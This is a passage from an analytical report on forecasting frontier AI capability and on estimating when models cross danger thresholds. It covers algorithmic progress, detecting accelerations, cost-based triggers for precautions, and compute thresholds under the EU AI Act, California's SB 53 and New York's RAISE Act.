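The plausible range is 1 (no progress) to 50. With training compute held constant, algorithmic progress would add 0.3 units of capability in a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), or about 7 ECI points (range 2 to 12). For a model that starts at an ECI of 150, the expected WeirdML score a year later would be 72% (range 64% to 79%).

The factor of 50 comes from the Llama 3.1 models, which have a slope of only 0.12. At that slope, a 50-fold gain adds 11 points, and this is the upper limit. Using the average slope instead would give almost 16 points, which is wrong because the factor of 50 depends on the lower slope. A lower slope also means that each multiple of compute adds fewer points, so the two errors partly cancel.

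The next table shows how many ECI points the frontier would gain in one year at three rates of growth in training compute, according to the central estimates from each Llama generation.

| Source of the estimates | Slope k | Yearly rise in b | No growth in compute | Fivefold growth | 25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 21.5 |
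| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 18.7 |

If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the three versions give almost exactly the same forecast, which matches the recent trend of 14 points. They agree because b is the part of that trend that growth in compute doesn't explain. The versions disagree if compute grows faster or slower than this, so a forecaster who expects a chip shortage, or expects a company to have a sudden surplus of chips, needs a wider range than one who expects the trend to continue.

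Each slope comes from just four models, all older than reasoning training. The equation also assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test.

Small experiments suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of public recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency less than doubled each year. The experiments left out companies' private methods and everything after pre-training, so progress at the frontier has probably been faster. If data is the main source of progress there too, knowing a new model's architecture will do little to help a forecaster recognise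 a break from past patterns.

### Testing for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon a forecaster could notice that progress had sped up. They simulated a sudden speed-up in the growth of model capabilities, with benchmarks that got harder at a steady rate. They estimated capabilities from the simulated scores as usual, then fitted two connected lines to the frontier. They counted a speed-up as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

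With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was raised from half the normal level to four times that level. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to detect.

The test also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has recently doubled, and that the test always detects a real doubling. In 100 such situations, it would give 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one in four alarms would be real.

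The test can also miss a real change. When Ho and colleagues ran it on actual models, it found a break in April 2024 with a 1.95-fold acceleration, just below their twofold threshold. The simulations may also be optimistic. Only 13 reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, so three months of real data contain about two new records. Epoch AI adds that the test is designed to detect a single sharp break, whereas a real acceleration may be gradual.

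A jump is easy to mistake for a faster pace when there are few models. Anthropic has an internal capability index, on a different scale from Epoch AI's, and METR published a graph of it with a trend of 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump with the large Mythos model, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted quite well. These readings lead to different forecasts, because a jump adds the same amount to every later prediction while a faster pace adds more each month.

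### When to refit and how much to widen

Because a formal test is unreliable, a forecaster should also watch the residuals, refitting the baseline after every new record and keeping a separate average for models that share a new training method. If the typical error is 3 points and nothing has changed, the average of four independent residuals will exceed +3 only about 2% of the time. The first four reasoning models averaged +5.1, so a threshold of +3 would have triggered a warning on 20 January 2025, four months after the first of them. This example slightly overstates how well the method works, because OpenAI made three of the four models and Epoch AI fitted the line using some later models.

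Four models released close together are enough to estimate a jump but not a new slope. Adding 5.1 points to the old line would have raised the prediction for GPT-5 from 138.4 to 143.5, still 6.5 points too low. The "no change" rule would have predicted the previous record, o3-pro's 147.5, which was 2.5 points too low. This rule adapts to a break as soon as the next record appears, so it is a good check on a fitted line for forecasts a few months ahead.

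For longer forecasts, the range must allow for a break that hasn't happened yet. The 2024 break added 4.7 points immediately and another 7.8 points per year, so a similar break halfway through the coming year would add 8.6 points by the end of that year. This table combines that possibility with a typical error of 3 points.

| Assumed chance of a break within the year | 90% range around the central forecast |
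|---|---|
| None | −4.9 to +4.9 |
| 10% | −4.8 to +8.7 |
| 25% | −4.5 to +11.1 |

The frontier ECI has had one clear break in about three and a half years, so a 25% chance of a break per year is a reasonable starting assumption, though a single event is very weak evidence. If 25% is right, the ordinary 90% range would contain the result only about 70% of the time. For a forecast two months ahead, the chance of a break falls to about 4%, and the upper limit of the range needs to rise from 4.9 to 5.6 points.

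The table covers only upward breaks. If compute stopped growing, the frontier would gain 6 to 10 points in a year instead of 14, so anyone who thinks that is likely should lower the bottom of the range too.

Some warning signs appear before there are enough test results to show that a pattern has changed. The most useful is a new stage of training that several developers adopt at about the same time, especially if it lets models learn from answers that computers can check. A published loss curve is direct evidence about pre-training, but it may come out months after the change. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also watches AI companies' revenue, the productivity of AI researchers and the price of computing power. That price might rise if algorithms improved much faster than the supply of chips grew. These signs are weaker because each can change for other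 reasons. For example, Todd notes that revenue growth had sped up mainly because of Anthropic, and might slow now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI.

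## Estimating the chance that a danger threshold is crossed

To estimate how likely Grok 4.7 is to need stronger safeguards, an official needs a *danger threshold* as well as a forecast of the model's capability index. A danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires those safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its levels to two, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and a Critical model could open up new ones. For hacking, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines High as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help,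 or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

Neither definition includes a score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer only 10% for quantitative thresholds because the developer named the benchmarks it would run, including Cybench, but not the results that would trigger safeguards. A forecaster therefore has to work out how general capability relates to tests of dangerous abilities, and then how those tests relate to a threshold written in words.

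### From general to dangerous capabilities

Models' scores on knowledge tests are closely related to their general capability and training compute. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared both measures with results on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
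| Cyber-security | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Compute alone predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as general capability did, which is encouraging for forecasts from metadata. But even with a correlation of 0.86, a forecaster who knows a model's general capability exactly still has about half the typical error of one who guesses the average, if the relationship is roughly linear (√(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 0.51). These figures also come from 2024 and from a test of what models know, whereas most thresholds concern what they can do.

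The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures their hacking ability by the length of the hacking tasks they complete with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model changed the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for general software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months, so hacking and software skills had advanced at nearly the same pace.

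The estimate was less stable over time. In November 2025 the estimated doubling time had been eight months, which implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, compared with 5.9-fold at the February rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because both models completed nearly all of its longest tasks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the gap with a cyber index. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. If the cyber trend rises at the general index's pace of 14 points a year, seven months is about 8 points. Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above the general trend line in June, so a forecaster watching only that line would have had little warning of a jump in hacking ability.

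Knowing the developer, the model's name and its approximate date would not have revealed the jump either. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, but the version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was much stronger.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the cyber index, like every specialised index, is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The two will therefore rise together whether or not hacking skill has kept pace with general capability. Comparing them is still useful for spotting a single model that is unusually good or bad at hacking.

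Developers can also weaken the relationship on purpose. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be on the expected trend in automating AI research and far ahead of Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. It also judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

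### When test scores overstate the danger

A model can score well on a biology test without posing a real threat. Models now far outscore experts with doctorates or equivalent experience on AISI's biology questions, where the experts averaged 38%. But making a virus also takes laboratory skill, which a question-and-answer test doesn't measure.

The non-profit Active Site tested this skill directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices, who spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

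*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) collected forecasts of these results from 77 people. The median forecast for the group with language models was 27%. Superforecasters predicted 16% and virologists 40%. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were the least accurate, although the groups of forecasters were small.

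*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to link test scores to practical help. A regression would predict *uplift*, the improvement that a model gives to someone attempting a harmful task, from several public benchmarks:

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight fitted to earlier models. The benchmarks would differ by danger, with biology exams for biological threats and programming and hacking tests for cyberattacks. The design is sensible, but every data point needs a study like Active Site's, which can take months. Until there are many more such studies, a forecaster has to use judgment to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and allow for a large error.

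### How well people have forecast dangerous capabilities

The AI Digest survey for 2025 also asked whether OpenAI's official risk levels would rise during the year. OpenAI still used four levels at the time, from low to critical. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts and the outcomes.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-security | Low to medium | 60% | Rose |
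| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Rose |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of such probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1, and lower is better:

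(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

The respondents did no better than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. Three related outcomes at one company aren't enough to show whether the respondents were poor forecasters, and most of the error comes from the chemical and biological question.

On that question, many respondents argued that a model would struggle to help an expert develop a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known kind of threat, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. When either of two conditions is enough, the chance of crossing the threshold is at least as high as the chance of meeting the easier one.

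A company sets the official risk level of its own models and may raise it as a precaution. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Someone forecasting the official level therefore has to predict how cautious the company will be as well as what the model can do.

Specialists in biology made a larger error. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to predict when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

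People thus underestimated how fast test scores would rise and, in the Active Site trial, overestimated how useful models would be in the laboratory. These errors partly offset each other when estimating real danger, but not when the threshold is a test score.

### A decision worked by hand

Suppose a regulator can express its threshold as a score of 70% on a hacking benchmark, and the baseline predicts 60% for a new model. The typical error is 0.5 logits, the standard deviation derived earlier from the model-to-model differences that Mertens and colleagues found. The calculation starts by converting both scores to logits:

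threshold: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847

prediction: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

The gap is 0.442 logits, or 0.442 / 0.5 = 0.88 standard deviations. About 19% of a bell curve lies more than 0.88 standard deviations above its centre, so the model has about a 19% chance of crossing the threshold, even though the best guess is that it won't.

Whether 19% is high enough to act on depends on the costs. Let p be the chance of crossing, M the cost of a miss (a dangerous model without precautions) and F the cost of a false alarm (precautions for a safe model). Going without precautions costs p × M on average, and taking them costs (1 − p) × F. Precautions also impose a burden when the model really is dangerous, so M is the harm they would prevent minus that burden. They are worth taking when:

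p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should take precautions when a model's estimated chance of crossing the threshold is above 1/11, or 9.1%. This model's estimated chance is above that, so the regulator should take precautions for it.

The rule can also be turned into a score that triggers precautions. A bell curve has 9.1% of its area more than 1.335 standard deviations above the centre, so the prediction has to be that far below the threshold:

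0.847 − 1.335 × 0.5 = 0.180, which is a score of 54.5%

With half the error, the trigger rises:

0.847 − 1.335 × 0.25 = 0.514, which is a score of 62.6%

The model predicted to score 60% would then have only a 3.9% chance of crossing the threshold and would not need precautions. A more accurate forecast spares more of the safe models from precautions. If the forecast is less accurate, the regulator should act earlier, because more of the dangerous models may have modest predicted scores.

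This table gives the trigger for other cost ratios. The last column uses an error of 0.69 logits, from the earlier example where the model's training compute was known only to within a factor of 10.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act above this chance | Trigger, error 0.25 | Trigger, error 0.5 | Trigger, error 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 25% | 66% | 62% | 59% |
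| 10 | 9.1% | 63% | 54% | 48% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 60% | 48% | 39% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 57% | 42% | 32% |

### What the calculation assumes

OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking challenges between August and November 2025. A forecaster who expected no change from the August score, with an error of 0.5 logits, would have given a score above 70% about a one in 9,000 chance. The November model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was built for programming, which may explain part of the jump. But a regulator concerned about hacking has to expect models like it, so the past spread in scores still applies to its forecasts.

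One way to allow for this is to average over the possibility of a break. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a new training method has added 0.5 logits to every model. In the worked example, the chance of crossing is 55% if it has and 19% if it hasn't. The combined chance is 0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 19%, or about 28%.

Assuming normally distributed prediction errors is reasonable near the threshold but risky far below it. Under a normal distribution, a model predicted to score 30% has a 0.03% chance of passing 70%. Under a distribution with the same standard deviation but more frequent large errors (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the chance is about 0.4%, 12 times as high. The difference matters only if failing to flag a dangerous model is hundreds of times as harmful as a false alarm, which some people believe is true for biological weapons.

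The hardest assumption to defend is that a score can stand for the threshold. If the regulator thinks 70% is about right but could be off by 0.3 logits either way, this uncertainty adds to the forecast's own error:

√(0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.58

The chance of crossing then rises from 19% to 22%.

The error in predicting dangerous capability from general capability works the same way and can be much larger. Suppose the official on 28 July expects Grok 4.7 to match Grok 4.5's general ECI of about 154, with a typical error of 3 points, and would want safeguards if it scored above 160 on the cyber index. The gap is 6 points, or two standard deviations, so the chance of crossing would be 2.3% if general capability predicted hacking ability exactly. But models with the same general capability differ in hacking ability. If that difference has a standard deviation of 4 points, which would make Mythos Preview's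 8-point lead unusual but not extraordinary, the total error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points and the chance is 11.5%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, including this second source of error would lead the official to take precautions that the 2.3% estimate would not justify.

### Why people disagree about the costs

The drawbacks of caution are easy to observe. When OpenAI suspected that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cyber-security, it slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that, after release, safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop tasks, including ones unrelated to cyber-security.

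Withholding a model that is good at hacking also keeps it from defenders. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. A regulator who counts this benefit will consider false alarms more harmful.

The harm from a miss is much harder to estimate, because the worst outcomes are rare. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute study put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the written test. Taken literally, that increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Parry and colleagues asked respondents about a slightly broader kind of outbreak. Their median forecast rose only a third as much, from 0.3% to 0.7%,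 when they were told to imagine a trial in which language models made novices five times as successful in the laboratory.

A threefold disagreement over harm moves the trigger less than halving the error does. When the error is 0.5 logits, raising the cost ratio from 10 to 30 lowers the trigger by about 6 points, while halving the error at a ratio of 10 raises it by 8. The larger disagreement is over how much of the harm one developer's precautions would prevent. Those precautions may prevent very little if a rival already offers an equally capable model without safeguards. In another of the institute's scenarios, safeguards reduced the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, but only in combination with something no AI developer can bring about alone, a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers.

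A delay costs the developer revenue, but most victims of an attack would be other people, so a developer that considers only its own losses will use too low a ratio.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the precaution. If Grok 4.7 turns out to be harmless, booking a team to test its hacking ability wastes some staff time, but blocking its release for three months would do far more harm. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as wasting a booking, the official should book the test whenever the chance of crossing the threshold exceeds 1%. Even the overconfident estimate of 2.3% would justify that, though neither estimate would justify a precaution for which a missed danger is only three times as bad as a false alarm.

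### When to wait for a test

A regulator can also put off the decision until someone has tested the model. The regulator can estimate the test's value by comparing the average loss with and without it. This table uses the worked example, in which the chance of crossing the threshold is 19% and a miss counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Policy | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm | Average loss, in false alarms |
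|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 19% | 0% | 1.89 |
| Precautions based on the present forecast | 0% | 81% | 0.81 |
| Decide after a forecast with half the error | 1% | 22% | 0.32 |
| Decide after a perfect test | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The perfect test is worth 0.81 times the cost of a false alarm, and halving the forecast's error is worth 0.49 times that cost. If a false alarm would cost a developer €10 million in precautions for a safe model, the regulator could justify spending up to €8.1 million on the test, including the cost of any delay, and up to €4.9 million on the better forecast.

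Real tests are sometimes wrong, partly because testers may not get a model to perform at its best. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would reduce the average loss to 0.23, still lower than the loss with the improved forecast. If it caught only 80% of dangerous models, the loss would be 0.42, and the improved forecast would be the better choice.

In practice, the forecaster may be unable to halve the error. Much of it comes from what the developer did after pre-training and from how good the particular model is at hacking. More work on compute estimates won't reveal either, but a test measures both directly.

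The value of a perfect test is the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F, so it is greatest when the chance of crossing equals the trigger, here 9.1%, and shrinks as the chance moves away from it. For the model predicted to score 30%, a perfect test would be worth about 0.004 false alarms under a bell curve, because it would almost never change the decision. A test would also almost never change the decision for a model that is nearly certain to cross, so the regulator should put the safeguards in place and use the testers' time to check that they work.

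Waiting for more test results is safe only if the model can't do much harm in the meantime. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that early evaluations of Astra could not rule out Critical capability, and it tightened security while it tested further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). If the model had not met the threshold, the precautions would have slowed work unnecessarily for 25 days, a much smaller burden than applying the full safeguards for as long as the model was in use.

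Tests can also be too easy to measure a model's full ability. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time, even with a tight token limit. If the danger threshold is below the hardest task, this result shows that the model has crossed it. If the threshold is higher, the test can't rule the danger out, and a regulator who waited for it will still have to decide from a forecast.

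## Laws and company policies that act before testing

Lawmakers who regulate every model above a certain amount of training compute are in effect using compute alone to predict which models will be capable enough to need extra precautions. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York.

### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training (European Commission, *Article 52*, law as of 27 July 2026). A company that expects to stay below the threshold should keep checking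 its compute throughout training, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The company must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that these duties can apply even to a model that the public never uses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts if it is essential to a product or service for others.

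A company can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as forecast test scores, but not with planned safeguards. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially, which should include a forecast that turns out to be too low. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

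*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high capability isn't enough, because the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. That would give companies a second ground for rebuttal, though the Commission assumes in its guidelines that the two normally go together.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started training one and intend to use that many. Fine-tuning counts towards the total. The developer must publish a report on the model by the time it is released. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require a company to pass any particular test.

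Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Compute line | What the developer knows when the duty begins | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Planned compute; perhaps forecast scores | Notify within two weeks; evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
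| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Intended compute; last year's revenue | Publish a report at release and, for large developers, a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents |

### How often a compute line is wrong

Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models, while the EU and California compute thresholds differ only tenfold. If the differences in efficiency follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 0.63 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), or a factor of about 4.3.

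This lets us estimate how often a model will perform as well as a typical model trained with more compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is one order of magnitude below the EU threshold. That is 1 / 0.63 = 1.59 standard deviations, so it has a 5.6% chance of matching a typical model at the threshold.

| Training compute | Chance of matching a typical 10²⁵ model | Chance of matching a typical 10²⁶ model |
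|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 5.6% | under 0.1% |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 0.8% |
| 10²⁵ | 50% | 5.6% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 78% | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 94% | 50% |

These figures apply to predictions that already take the developer and release period into account. A law that ignores both will lead to more mistakes. Measuring compute more precisely would hardly help, because the 30% error the Commission permits is much smaller than a factor of 4.3.

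The best compute threshold depends on what crossing it triggers. Suppose the regulator is worried about any model as capable as a typical one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule from the previous section puts the threshold at about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If crossing the threshold leads only to a cheap test, false alarms matter less. With a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

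*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposed international agreements that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This thousandfold range is too wide to come only from different estimates of what compute can achieve, so some of it must reflect different views of how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model.

### One miss and one false alarm

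Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU threshold, and that training GPT-4.5 took at least 6.4 × 10²⁵, well over it. Yet R1 has a higher ECI than GPT-4.5 (139.7 versus 137.6).

When the two models came out in early 2025, the record was 142.7, held by OpenAI's o1. If "the most advanced models" meant those within 4 points of the record, R1 would be a miss and GPT-4.5 a false alarm. A stricter or looser definition would remove one of the errors but never both, because the model below the line scored higher than the one above it. (The EU's duties did not yet apply, so this is a test of the line and not of how either company complied.)

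California's threshold may exclude more models. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If California counts compute the same way Anthropic does, those models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still be covered if any of its models, such as Mythos, exceeded the threshold, but it would not have to publish the law's release report for the others.

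A general capability index can also fail to flag a specialised model. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate it anyway, partly because the Act mentions biological sequences among the kinds of input and output to consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its usual test for those is more than 10²³ FLOP and an ability to generate language, images or video. ESM3 clearly meets the first part but may not meet the second. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, had a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which ESM3 exceeds.

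### How many models will pass each line

A regulator also needs to know how many models it will have to deal with. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. Finally, they divided this training compute between models of different sizes as developers had from 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The table gives their median forecasts with 90% intervals.

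| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its low and high scenarios. Both studies rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

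Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–2023, and all the actual counts fell inside their intervals. But they built the method with data from those years, so this was not a real backtest. Its estimate for the end of 2024 is better evidence. It gave 23 models above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI counted 24, although the researchers had set the size of that year's largest model by hand. By April 2025, Epoch AI's count was 30, with two models above 10²⁶. Six of the 30 had appeared in two months. That pace was faster than the median forecast, but if it continued, the count would stay within the interval.

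The forecast for 2026 is much harder to check. Costa's audit found no public compute estimate for any of the closed models it covered from that year, so any outside count is partly guesswork. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU line in the coming months, which fits the median forecast of 32 for the year. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the forecast of 24 models above the 10²⁶ line may be too high, since Anthropic is one of the most prolific frontier developers and most of its models have stayed below that line.

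Counts like these put pressure on the Commission to raise its threshold, which it can do without a new Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

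Another option is a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 14 to 16 models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run, with little change up to 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady. However, a company would need to know its rivals' compute to tell whether its own model was covered, so the regulator would have to publish a figure in advance.

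### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they can be applied before training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can't know a model's test results until it has been built or its effect on society until people use it. A duty to handle training data carefully is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applies. Compute also takes little effort to estimate, and the methods are fairly well established.

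It is harder for outsiders to check. The companies that run data centres could in principle verify a developer's figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to do so. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many concluded that it didn't.

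The main objection is that compute is a weak guide to risk. It doesn't measure how widely people will use a model, and Bommasani and colleagues add that distillation and synthetic training data make compute harder to count. The EU's count, for instance, excludes the compute used to train a teacher model but includes the compute used to generate discarded samples of private synthetic data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the main existing thresholds also ignore the compute a model uses when it runs. A developer could therefore keep training compute below a threshold and compensate by having the model reason for longer.

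Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an "initial filter" to find models that deserve a closer look. The error rates support this. Many false alarms are acceptable if the flagged models are then tested, because the test will clear most of the harmless ones. But nobody tests the models that the filter misses, so those errors go uncorrected. A compute filter therefore needs a low threshold and some way to bring in models below it, such as the Commission's power of designation.

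The EU's compute threshold is only partly a filter, because the duties to reduce risks and protect the model begin at the same time as the duty to evaluate it. California's threshold is closer to a pure filter, since disclosure costs a developer much less than delaying a model. But it is ten times higher than the EU's, and under the cost rule it should be lower because California's duties are lighter.

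### Adding other predictors

**Developer.** Knowing the developer reduces the typical error in the MMLU-Pro data from about a sixfold difference in compute to about a fourfold one. That helps forecasters but is awkward in law, because an efficient company would face a lower compute threshold than its competitors. Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on a company's general size, since a small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek did. SB 53 does use revenue, but only to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

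A compute threshold can be adjusted for release date, but whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, then by August 2026 a developer could match a typical 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2024 with 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger should have lowered the threshold to that figure. But the Act is concerned with the most advanced models, whose compute had been growing fivefold a year, and keeping up with that growth would raise the threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses more models that reach the given level of danger and covers more that are no longer among the most advanced.

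California's vetoed SB 1047 set a training-cost threshold of $100 million, and the first version of the RAISE Act to pass New York's legislature combined that sum with 10²⁶ operations. Training cost mostly measures the same thing as compute, so it adds little to a forecast. A cost threshold does exempt cheap projects, and the amount of compute it allows rises each year as chips get cheaper. The same version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addresses the teacher-model problem without requiring anyone to convert a teacher's help into FLOP.

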